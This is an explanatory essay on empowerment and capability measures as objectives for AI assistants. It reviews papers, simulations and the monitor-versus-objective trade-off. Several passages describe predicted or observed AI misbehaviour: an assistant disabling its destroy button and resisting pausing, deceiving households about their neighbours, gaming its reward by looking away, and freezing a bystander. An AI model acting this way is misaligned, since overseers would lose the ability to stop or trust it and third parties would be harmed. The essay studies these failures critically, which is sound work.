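Random simulations work badly in complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore estimate effective empowerment from records of what people did and what followed. They train neural networks to turn each situation, with and without the person's action, into a list of numbers, and to do the same for each future state. Training pulls a situation's numbers towards those of the futures that really followed it and away from those of other futures. Comparing the results with and without the action then gives an estimate of

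log [*P*(future | situation, action) / *P*(future | situation)].

If the assistant mishears Fay 30% of the time and she uses the commands equally often, each command raises the probability of the right result from 25% to 70%. When that result occurs, it is worth log₂ 2.8 = 1.49 bits. When the assistant mishears her, her command has lowered the probability of the actual result from 25% to 10%, which is worth −1.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.64 bits, as before. The assistant receives these values as its reward and learns to raise their total over time, so it will sometimes give up some of Fay's influence now to give her more later.

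In the grid with two blocks, the older method did as well as the new one and learned faster. With more blocks, the new method did better, while the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tried Overcooked, a cooking game in which their assistant passed ingredients to a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 for the older empowerment method. The random assistant is the most informative comparison because the other two methods did worse than it. In the other two kitchens, the new method scored 72 and 8.4, compared with 59 and 6.0 for the random assistant.

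No real people took part. The reward also covers only one person, so it does not account for whether widening her options narrows a bystander's. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the reward's sign would produce an assistant that reduces someone's influence, which a person could use against political opponents.

### Leaving the unpredictable parts to the person

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. The mutual information between a person's next token and the text that follows can't exceed the entropy of that token. So if a language model can easily predict the next token, the person gains little influence by typing it. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the person has a real choice.

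To train it, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs and cut each one at a random point. The assistant learned to write the next *i*\* tokens of the original program, where

*i*\* = the largest *i* for which −log₂ *P*(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η.

This is the longest continuation whose cumulative likelihood exceeds 2^−η. The method needs no ratings because it trains on text the programmer wrote.

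Suppose the same method trained an assistant on Eli's letters. One letter says "I look forward to hearing from you about the night shifts", and the text is cut after "forward". A language model gives "to", "hearing", "from" and "you" probabilities of 99%, 95%, 99% and 98%, but gives "about" only 10% and "the" 50%. The cumulative likelihood is 91% after "you", 9% after "about" and 5% after "the". With η at 0.32, the threshold is 80%, so the assistant learns to stop after "you". Raising η to 4 lowers the threshold to 6%, so the assistant learns to write "about" too, which takes a small decision away from Eli.

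Ellis and colleagues used the strict threshold in simulation, where another language model stood in for the programmer on 554 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems solved. "Fixed length" is an assistant trained to write the programmer's next 20 tokens, and "best rival" is the best of all the alternatives, which included untrained models.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empowerment | Fixed length | Best rival |
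|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

The empowerment assistant came first every time, though with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer its lead was within the margin of error. The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract of an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline. The gain over the fixed-length assistant averages about 107% and is close to 192% in only one pairing.

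Acceptance rates would have been a poor guide to which assistant helped most. When both the assistant and the programmer were Llama models, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained model limited to ten tokens and 32% from the empowerment assistant. Yet it solved only 15.6% of problems with the untrained model, far fewer than with the empowerment assistant.

Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people work on a Python problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the empowerment assistant with the looser threshold, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen people said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least that strong would have a 1.5% chance of occurring. Participants accepted 8.1% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions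 and 6.2% of the other model's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the empowerment assistant. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. Participants might have liked an untrained model as much if it had suggested less.

The human study measured what people liked and kept, which is evidence about satisfaction. The simulations compared the empowerment assistant only with other assistants. Neither test shows whether people could do more with the empowerment assistant than alone, or what they could still do after losing it.

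### How close this comes to capability

Empowerment based on potential actions resembles the size of a capability set. It counts Fay's ability to phone her son even if she never does, and a button that Ben's screen reader cannot reach adds nothing to his score. It also favours help that leaves the person in charge. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot can clear a blocked hallway or carry the person down it, and clearing it lets them go wherever they like.

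Effective empowerment loses much of this. In the last two rows of Fay's table, it is zero whether she chooses the radio every day or can get nothing else. Sen distinguished fasting from starving to avoid this confusion. The measure also has the problem of adaptation, because an assistant gains little by protecting an option that someone like Cara has given up on. Myers and colleagues defend it as helping people reach the states they want instead of every possible state. This is an advantage when many of the possible states are worthless. The measure also needs only records of ordinary behaviour.

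In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig show how badly the original measure can go wrong in such cases. In their example, a person has three moves and four possible goals. One assistant blocks all the goals but gives her a board of seven useless switches. At each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. She can reach one of four goals at one of three moves, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the switches. Du and colleagues count only final states, but the switches still score higher on their measure, at 6 bits to 2.3.

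Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if the person ignored the switches. But neither version measures whether controls do what people intend. If Fay's assistant swapped all four commands, so that asking for the radio phoned her son, her actions would still determine the results perfectly and she would still have 2 bits of empowerment. She might learn the new commands, but that would be hard for someone who has begun to forget things.

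Myers and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of worthless options. They prove that, over a long enough horizon,

√*E* ≤ (β/*e*) × *J*,

where *E* is effective empowerment, *J* is the person's average reward, β is how reliably the person chooses better actions, and *e* is about 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible wants are spread evenly over all states, so that the position of a useless switch is as likely to matter to her as anything else.

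A designer can drop that assumption by choosing which parts of the world to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the components of the future state an agent seeks to control. A sensor for Fay could include her meals and phone calls and leave out the colour of the display. Somebody then has to decide what to include, which is the same problem that divides Sen and Nussbaum. Another approach is to score how well a person could attain each of several goals, but somebody has to choose those goals too.

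Ellis and colleagues' method has a version of this problem because it leaves unpredictable choices to the person, and those aren't always the ones that matter. It might leave Eli to choose between "keen" and "eager", which hardly matters. But most applicants agree to a background check, so it might write that agreement for Eli even though the choice matters a great deal.

Empowerment can also conflict with a goal the person has already chosen. The hovering copilot kept the player's options open by preventing the landing, which was the point of the game. Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of their approach, and give the example of a family who can take fewer kinds of holiday after having a child. Few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for this reason. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with help towards specific goals, but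 the assistant would then need to know those goals. Capability theorists would distinguish between options a person gives up and options somebody else takes away. An empowerment score falls by the same amount in either case, so a designer who wants that distinction has to add it.

Finally, an assistant could raise its score by observing less. Suppose it rains on half of all days, always after dark clouds, and Fay takes her umbrella exactly when she sees them. An assistant that also sees the clouds can already predict the rain, so it learns nothing more from her action and credits her with no influence. If it turns its camera away from the window, her umbrella predicts the rain perfectly, and the assistant credits her with 1 bit of influence over the weather. Myers and colleagues warn more generally that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could game the reward. Their method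 assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same things, and they leave tests without that assumption to later work. Until then, a developer could have a separate system record the situation and calculate the score, so that the assistant cannot gain by looking away.

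## Widening options fairly for many people

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Suppose Fay's grocery shop has four delivery slots a day, and her neighbour Gus uses each equally often. His choice of slot gives him 2 bits of influence over when his food arrives. If Fay's assistant reserves three of the slots every morning in case she wants them, Gus has to take the fourth, and his influence falls to zero. Nobody told the assistant to harm Gus, but its score doesn't include his loss.

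### What a bystander loses

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They define it by comparing a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. Let *J* be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting slightly less. The bystander's loss is

*D* = *J*(with the reference assistant) − *J*(with the trained assistant),

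and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is above zero. The researchers also prove that this happens whenever the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough to outweigh any good it does the bystander in other ways. That is not far from restating the definition, so the experiments matter more.

In these, a simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes in the way. The assistant could move boxes. One version learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and another learned to get the user to their current goal. The reference assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and the table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

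| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The clearest result is in the last row, where the assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the two people came close. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's empowerment score already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so that assistant had less to gain from freezing anyone. If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from how the researchers calculated the score and not from any concern for the bystander.

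The rates in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. Any loss counts, however small, and the researchers estimated empowerment from random simulations, so an assistant with no real effect on the bystander would seem to cause a loss in about half of the layouts. The paper describes no stricter test for these 400 layouts. They are also unusual, because the program that generated them started the user in a spot that boxes could block. The differences between the two assistants in the last two rows are too large to be chance, but 56% is not an estimate of how often an assistant harms a neighbour in real situations.

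Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander can also depend on what it is compared with. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment compared with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander, but not compared with having no assistant. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode, which is harmful by either comparison.

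An obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When it instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

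Fay might reasonably object to paying for an assistant that gives her neighbour's options the same weight as hers. Another drawback is that the sum does not depend on how the bits are shared, so five bits for Fay and one for Gus score the same as three each.

### From possible goals to one person's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) use axioms about how a measure of human power should behave to derive a different objective. Their assistant starts with a list of goals that a person might have, without trying to find out what anyone wants. Each goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Fay has eaten a hot dinner. The assistant also has a model of how she would act if she had each goal, including the mistakes she would make.

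For each goal, the assistant calculates a number *C* between 0 and 1. If the goal is already met, *C* is 1. Otherwise *C* is γ times the average value of *C* in the states that could come next, where γ is slightly below 1. The result is the probability that Fay would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced a little for every step of delay. Several formulas satisfy the axioms for *C*, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the easiest one.

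A person's power, in bits, is then

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ is greater than 1. Take ζ = 2, and leave aside delays and goals already met. If Fay can attain either of two goals for certain, her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she has four goals to choose from but each is a coin toss, her power is log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. With ζ = 1, both situations would give 1 bit, so a larger ζ gives more credit to options that work reliably.

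This fixes one fault of empowerment. When Fay's assistant swapped her four commands, her empowerment stayed the same. But if she kept using the commands in the usual way, she would never get what she asked for, so *C* would be zero for all four goals. The measure also suits people like Cara who have stopped hoping for much, because the list includes goals they don't currently have. The assistant therefore gains by protecting options they have given up on.

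Four requirements do most of the work in producing the formula:

- The names of the goals do not matter, unreachable goals add nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher. With continuity, this forces a sum over goals of some function of *C*.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This means that the function must curve upwards.
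- Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations ranks higher. This leaves only *C*^ζ.
- Power in independent parts of life adds up. If Fay can choose any of four dinners and either of two people to phone, she has eight combinations, and log₂ 8 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 2. This forces the logarithm.

The second requirement is the most debatable. Suppose Fay's attempts to see her son would succeed 60% of the time and her attempts to see a doctor 30% of the time. If these chances changed to 70% and 20%, the formula would give her more power. Nussbaum would object, because she does not let one central capability make up for a shortfall in another. Heitzig and Potham's axioms treat all goals alike, so the measure gives seeing a doctor no more weight than having a second dessert to choose from, unless the designer writes the difference into the list.

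The axioms do not fix ζ either. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose any of *k* outcomes with certainty then has log₂ *k* bits, and someone who faces a pure lottery over the same outcomes has −log₂ *k*.

### From one person's power to everyone's

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum now runs over people and ξ determines how strongly the formula favours the less powerful. Some of the axioms are the same as before, with people in place of goals. Two others shape the result. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave *P* unchanged, and transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise it. Where the formula for one person rewards concentrating capability on a few goals, this one penalises concentrating power in a few people.

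With ξ = 1, a person with *I* bits has as much power as someone who can attain any of 2^*I* goals for certain, and *P* depends on the sum of 1/2^*I* over all people.

| Power of two people, in bits | Equivalent number of certain goals | Sum of bits | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 8 and 8 | 6 | **2.00** |
| 5 and 1 | 32 and 2 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 and 2 | 1,024 and 4 | **12** | 1.99 |

In the first row, *P* is −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2. The last row has twice as much power in total but a slightly lower *P*, because the weaker person has fallen from 3 bits to 2. Someone with 2 bits adds 1/4 to the sum, so *P* stays below 2 however much power the other person has.

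The formula is less severe for small changes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham (2025), works out the trade-offs for people with many options. Taking one option from a person who has *k* is acceptable if it gives two more to somebody else who has *k*, or five more to somebody who has twice as many. Most people who care about inequality could probably accept these trade-offs.

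The protection for people with very little is weaker than it looks, though. Heitzig and Potham want to stop an assistant from taking away a person's last choice, which would move that person from 1 bit to zero. They prove that, with ξ = 1, no gain for one other person who also starts at 1 bit can justify this. But if two other people each go from 1 bit to 3, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so *P* rises and the assistant should make the trade.

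In general, the guarantee holds against 2^ξ − 1 other people. To protect one resident's last choice against a million others, a city would need a ξ of about 20. A small gain for one person with 2 bits would then count about as much as the same gain for each of a million people with 3 bits. This is close to the worst-off-first rule and has the same drawback. Heitzig and Potham defend their strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights. A city that wants such rights would do better to state them as separate limits than to look for a ξ that produces them.

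*P* also depends on how many people the designer counts. Two people with 3 bits each give a *P* of 2.00, but if a third person with 3 bits moves in, *P* falls to 1.42, although nobody has lost anything. The formula is therefore suitable only for comparing outcomes for the same people. Heitzig and Potham accept that questions about population size and who counts as human will arise in very large settings. A similar problem could arise on an ordinary street like Fay's, where a developer could raise the assistant's score by leaving Gus off the list.

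### How the assistant would behave

The assistant has to plan ahead, so Heitzig and Potham also combine *P* over time. In the simplest version, the assistant adds up 2^(−η*P*) over all future steps, giving later steps less weight, and tries to keep the expected total low. With a larger η, it takes larger gains at other times to offset a collapse in people's power at one time. The assistant chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one, because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and maximising it fully could drive those to bad extremes.

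Heitzig and Potham prove some predictions about this assistant for very small models and offer others as hypotheses. One proof concerns choosing from a menu. Suppose Fay is nine times as likely to choose the item she wants as any other given item. With two items she chooses correctly 90% of the time, which gives her 0.70 bits when ζ is 2. With eight items she is right 56% of the time and has 1.34 bits, and with twenty she is right 32% of the time and has 1.05 bits. The assistant would therefore offer her about eight items, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

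Heitzig and Potham describe this as avoiding overwhelming people, but Fay would get something she did not want 44% of the time. People who choose more accurately would get longer menus, so with ζ at 2 they too would choose correctly only a little over half the time. A larger ζ helps. With ζ at 5, for example, Fay would get the two-item menu.

The assistant would also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose Fay gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces *C* by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, *C* is 0.89 for each of two possible orders. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again when her answers disagree, *C* rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers *C* to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the assistant should ask once and then obey.

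Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to commit in advance to how it will respond to certain commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. They also expect it to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to be wary of giving anyone the means to harm others.

When two people benefit equally from a resource, and their power grows in proportion to it, the assistant would divide it equally. The formula also adjusts for conversion factors, which are how much power each person gains from a given amount of the resource. Suppose Ann and Ben share six hours of tutoring, and each hour gives Ann one bit of power and Ben half a bit. With ξ = 1, *P* is highest when Ben gets three hours and twenty minutes and Ann gets the rest. Ben gets more time than Ann but still ends up one bit behind her. Dividing the hours equally would give him three, equalising their power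 would give him four, and maximising their total bits would give him none. If a resource is useless unless one person has all of it, the assistant would not divide it.

A less welcome prediction is that the assistant might deceive people about one another when the truth would leave them all less able to attain their goals. In a drought, for instance, it might tell every household that its neighbours were saving water, because people who believed this would save water too. London and Heidari would count this as deception even if everyone's options increased. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts, but the assistant could still lie when the benefit outweighed the penalty.

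The assistant would also usually disable a button that destroyed it, since pressing the button would permanently end its help to people. It would leave a pause button working unless people relied too heavily on the assistant or were too likely to press the button. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, where the assistant's help is worth 10 bits to a person, it allows pausing only if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11.

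That threshold appears too generous. The proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective uses 2 raised to minus the number of bits. Under the stated objective, with ξ and η equal to 1, the assistant would allow pausing only if the chance were below about 1 in 1,000. If its help were worth 2 bits, the limit would be about 1 in 3. As people came to depend more on the assistant, it would become less willing to let them stop it, which is the opposite of what most developers would want.

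Heitzig and Potham propose a partial remedy for dependence on the assistant. The assistant could plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. This would give it a reason to leave them able to manage without it.

No experiment has tested whether an assistant would share power among several people as the formulas predict. The only simulation seems to be the one in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, which used an earlier version of the objective. A simulated person stood behind a locked door, and the robot treated every open square as a place the person might want to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but a simulation with only one person couldn't test whether the robot would share power fairly or avoid harming bystanders. Heitzig and Potham promised a companion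 paper on estimating the measures in larger settings and testing them, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Who writes the list of goals

London and Heidari's model requires a list of fundamental capabilities. Heitzig and Potham present their approach as a way to avoid compiling one, but their assistant needs a list of possible goals, and how the designer divides up those goals can change the result.

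Suppose the assistant can keep only one of two services running for Fay. One reads out recipes and lets her cook any of eight dishes, and the other lets her phone her son or a friend. If the list of goals has "cook a meal" as one goal and the two calls as separate goals, the recipes are worth 0 bits and the phone is worth 1, so the assistant keeps the phone. If the list names each dish, the recipes are worth 3 bits and the assistant keeps the recipes, even though nothing about Fay's life has changed.

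Comparisons between people have the same problem. If Fay's list has eight dishes but Gus's has only "cook a meal", she has 3 bits and he has none, even if they cook equally well. A formula that strongly favours the less powerful would then direct help to Gus because of how somebody worded his list.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest removing the designer's discretion by making every possible state of the world a goal. But there are many more ways to set the useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example than there are things the person might want, so an assistant with these goals would again give her the switches.

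They also suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. This would not require data about any individual, but the list might omit a goal that few people have, and the assistant would then have no reason to protect it. A city could instead ask residents to help write the list, but it would then have to choose again between Nussbaum's fixed list and Sen's public reasoning.

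An assistant that could influence its own list could also raise its score that way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues plan a separate paper on how an objective based on attaining goals can exploit the choice of goals. They do not claim that this objective or empowerment is safe for an AI system to maximise. Replacing one with the other would change a good deal, because in their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures they compared agreed on the best state only about half the time. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also cautions that formal measures of empowerment may not be suitable targets for an AI agent.

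Developers could still use such measures to monitor a system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using a system's logs to estimate how much power its users retain, by comparing how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often they would reach it by chance. Fay's assistant could record how often she gets the call or recipe she is trying to get, although the log would need reliable evidence of what she was trying to do.

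Heitzig and Potham also consider using their formula as a constraint. Fay's assistant would then do what she asks, unless an action would make people's combined power over the long run lower than if it stayed at its present level. This fits a personal assistant better than maximising *P* for the whole street, and it would probably stop the assistant from reserving three delivery slots that Fay seldom uses. But the constraint applies to the combined figure, so Gus could still lose his last choice if two of his neighbours gained enough. To prevent that, the designer would need a separate constraint for each person, and with enough people there may be no action that satisfies every constraint.

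## Choosing the objective, the limits and the people who decide

Designers can use any measure as an objective the system maximises, as a limit on how it pursues another objective, or as a monitor that people check after release. A constraint that protected Gus's last delivery slot, for example, would use a measure of his options as a limit. How accurate the measure has to be depends on which use designers choose.

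### Objective, limit and monitor

An objective has to be accurate for every outcome the system could bring about, because the system will find whatever the measure overrates. A limit has to be accurate mainly near its threshold, so a city that requires each learner to master four tasks need not know whether a learner can do eleven or twelve. A monitor only has to show whether something has changed across many people, and independent errors mostly cancel out in a large group. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve response length, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company could act on that increase even if some of the flags were wrong. However, a company that tests hundreds of versions and always keeps the one with the best monitoring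 result is using its monitor as an objective.

Suppose the city's tutor again has twelve hours to divide, and gives *a* hours to Ann, *b* to Ben and *c* to Cara. Ann and Cara still master two tasks an hour and Ben one. This time, though, an hour adds 3 points to Ann's satisfaction, 2 to Ben's and 1 to Cara's. The city wants the largest total gain in satisfaction, provided that everyone masters at least τ tasks:

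maximise 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*

subject to *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 12, 2*a* ≥ τ, *b* ≥ τ and 2*c* ≥ τ.

| Minimum for each person | Hours (Ann / Ben / Cara) | Tasks mastered | Satisfaction gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 0 / 0 | 24 / 0 / 0 | 36 |
| 4 tasks | 6 / 4 / 2 | 12 / 4 / 4 | 28 |
| 6 tasks | 3 / 6 / 3 | 6 / 6 / 6 | 24 |
| 8 tasks | Impossible | – | – |

Ben needs τ hours to reach the minimum, Cara needs τ/2, and Ann gets the remaining hours. The total gain is therefore 36 − 2τ, so each task added to the minimum lowers total satisfaction by two points. The city can decide whether a higher minimum is worth that loss.

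With a minimum of four tasks, Ben and Cara end up at exactly four, because taking them further does nothing for the tutor's objective. Even a small overestimate of what they can do would therefore leave them below the minimum. If the city's estimate for Ben is as likely to be too high as too low, there is an even chance that he is below it. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a task, aiming for 4.8 tasks would cut that chance to about 5%, but it would also lower satisfaction by 1.6 points.

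### When no policy meets the limit

Bringing all three learners to eight tasks would take 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 hours, but the tutor has only 12. A program that solves the problem exactly will report that no solution exists. A trained system usually must still act, and developers often handle limits by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each violation.

Suppose the city subtracts λ points for every task by which anyone falls short of the minimum. If λ is below 1, Ann gets all twelve hours, even when the minimum is four tasks and the tutor could have met it. If λ is above 1, the tutor meets a minimum of four, as in the table. With a minimum of eight, it gives everyone four hours. Ann and Cara then master eight tasks and Ben masters four, so only Ben falls short. Raising the penalty does not help him, because an hour with Ann or Cara removes two missing tasks and an hour with Ben removes only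 one.

The city therefore needs to decide in advance what the tutor should do when it cannot meet the limit. If the tutor minimized the largest shortfall, it would divide the hours three, six and three, and everyone would reach six tasks. The tutor should also report the problem to a person, because the best remedy may be something it cannot do itself. Here the city could pay for four more hours or make the tutor work properly with Ben's screen reader. Shutting the tutor down would also stop it from violating the limit, but nobody would learn anything.

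### Five questions about a system

The evidence on the different measures suggests asking five questions, in this order:

1. Whom does the system affect besides its users? Users' satisfaction contains no information about these people, so they need their own term in the objective or their own limit.
2. Can people judge the outcome and leave? If they can, satisfaction is a reasonable objective. Each person must be able to leave alone without losing much, which the students on TikTok could not.
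3. Can the system change the signal? If it can, the signal is safer as a monitor, with somebody independent collecting it.
4. Do people convert the same resource differently? If they do, equal shares can leave some of them far behind, and the designer should set a minimum for what each person can do.
5. Can outsiders verify the measure? If they cannot, the organisation running the system can claim to respect a limit without doing so.

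| Question | Music recommender | General assistant | Ranking benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects whom besides users? | Musicians | People whom users write to or bargain with | Claimants, since officials are the users |
| Can people judge and leave? | Mostly | Only for some tasks | No |
| Can it change the signal? | Somewhat, by narrowing what people hear | Yes | Yes, by discouraging appeals |
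| Do people convert differently? | A little | A great deal | A great deal |
| Can outsiders verify? | Yes, with volunteers' listening histories | Partly, with test conversations | Yes, if the office publishes its records |

The music recommender can reasonably maximise satisfaction. Listeners know whether they like a song, and a bad recommendation wastes only three minutes. The company should ask listeners what they like as well as count plays, because play counts include songs that started automatically and that listeners didn't choose. It could reserve some recommendations for new musicians and monitor whether people's listening is narrowing. The recommender probably needs no capability standard beyond controls that everyone can use.

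Approval is a poor main objective for a general assistant because the assistant can influence what its users approve of. Developers can reward correct answers where someone can check them, set limits on deception and harm to third parties, and run randomised trials to monitor users' skills and wellbeing. But in many conversations, no available measure is good enough to maximise.

The benefits system should give no weight to satisfaction. Officials may like a ranking that makes their work easy, and claimants cannot see how it treats them or go to another office. A sensible objective would be to reduce hardship while people wait, subject to a maximum waiting time. Officials should also review a random sample of the claims the system ranks lowest, because nobody would otherwise discover the urgent cases it had missed. A fall in appeals would be weak evidence of success, since people who have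 given up do not appeal.

A maximum wait can also be impossible to meet. Suppose 120 claims arrive each day and officials can decide 100. If they start with no backlog and take claims in order, the wait grows by a fifth of a day every day and passes thirty days after about five months. No ranking can prevent this, because moving one claim up moves another down. The office needs more staff, and a system that only reorders the queue may hide the shortage for a while.

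### Neutrality and paternalism

Going beyond preferences gives a developer influence over how other people live. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for restraint. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Scale adds to this worry because one developer's mistake could reach hundreds of millions of users at once, while people who make their own choices make different mistakes.

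Critics reply that no training objective is neutral. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that even safety rules contain unacknowledged values. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help to optimise a factory farm, which also raises ethical questions. Preference training has the same problem. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings equates what is good for people with what they approve of at that moment, before they know the consequences. OpenAI accepts that deciding what "helpful and safe" means involves value judgements. Its goals for the Spec also include maintaining its own licence to operate, so it has an interest in how those judgements are made.

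The reply refutes the claim to neutrality but does not remove the worry about power. Even if a developer cannot avoid having some influence, that does not entitle it to more. A default that users can see and change imposes much less on them than a hidden one they cannot escape. Whether users can see and change the default therefore seems a better test than whether the objective mentions preferences.

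Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as universities, want developers to do more than prevent harm. They define positive alignment as building AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that vary with context and that users direct. They say safety work provides a "floor without ceiling". For example, an AI tutor could follow every rule against deception and dangerous advice without teaching anyone anything. They also suggest that training towards flourishing might prevent faults such as sycophancy, instead of leaving developers to fix each one after it appears. They base this on an analogy with psychology, where work on wellbeing has also reduced psychiatric symptoms, but the hypothesis still needs testing in AI.

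Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories about what makes a life good: happiness, getting what one wants, goods such as friendship that matter whether or not one wants them, and the exercise of human excellences. They would draw on all four, but the theories conflict in the hardest cases. After months of ghostwriting, Eli is happy and has what he wants, but he has lost a skill. The researchers would let the user decide, and they distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Eli could authorise the tutor to hold him to his goal of learning to write. This works if he chooses before the tutor has changed what he wants, but not for a benefit claimant, who cannot choose a different ranking system.

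Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems on norms negotiated for their roles. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. People who disagree about religion can still agree that a benefits officer should be impartial and that an adviser should disclose a commission. This makes the approach attractive for general assistants, which have no single measure to maximise.

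Human roles are a limited guide, however, because an assistant advises many more people than a friend does. A friend can recommend a quiet beach without harm, but an assistant that recommends it to a million people ruins it. Old norms may also favour the people who shaped them, and somebody has to organise the negotiation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they disagreed. OpenAI still decided which changes to adopt, so participants had much less power than Bondi and colleagues would give them.

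The people who decide should differ between the three systems. Listeners can mostly govern a music recommender through its settings. For benefit claims, a legislature should set the criteria and the maximum wait, and claimants need a right of appeal because they cannot take their claims elsewhere. A general assistant probably needs personal settings for matters that concern only the user and public rules for effects on everyone else.

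### Published policies

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, says Claude should hold people's attention only as a good friend would, by being of real value to them. Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing but respect their right to decide matters within their own lives, and should avoid flattery and moralising. Anthropic accepts a person's reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Under this policy Claude should coach Eli in January, but the guidance is less clear after his preferences have changed. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

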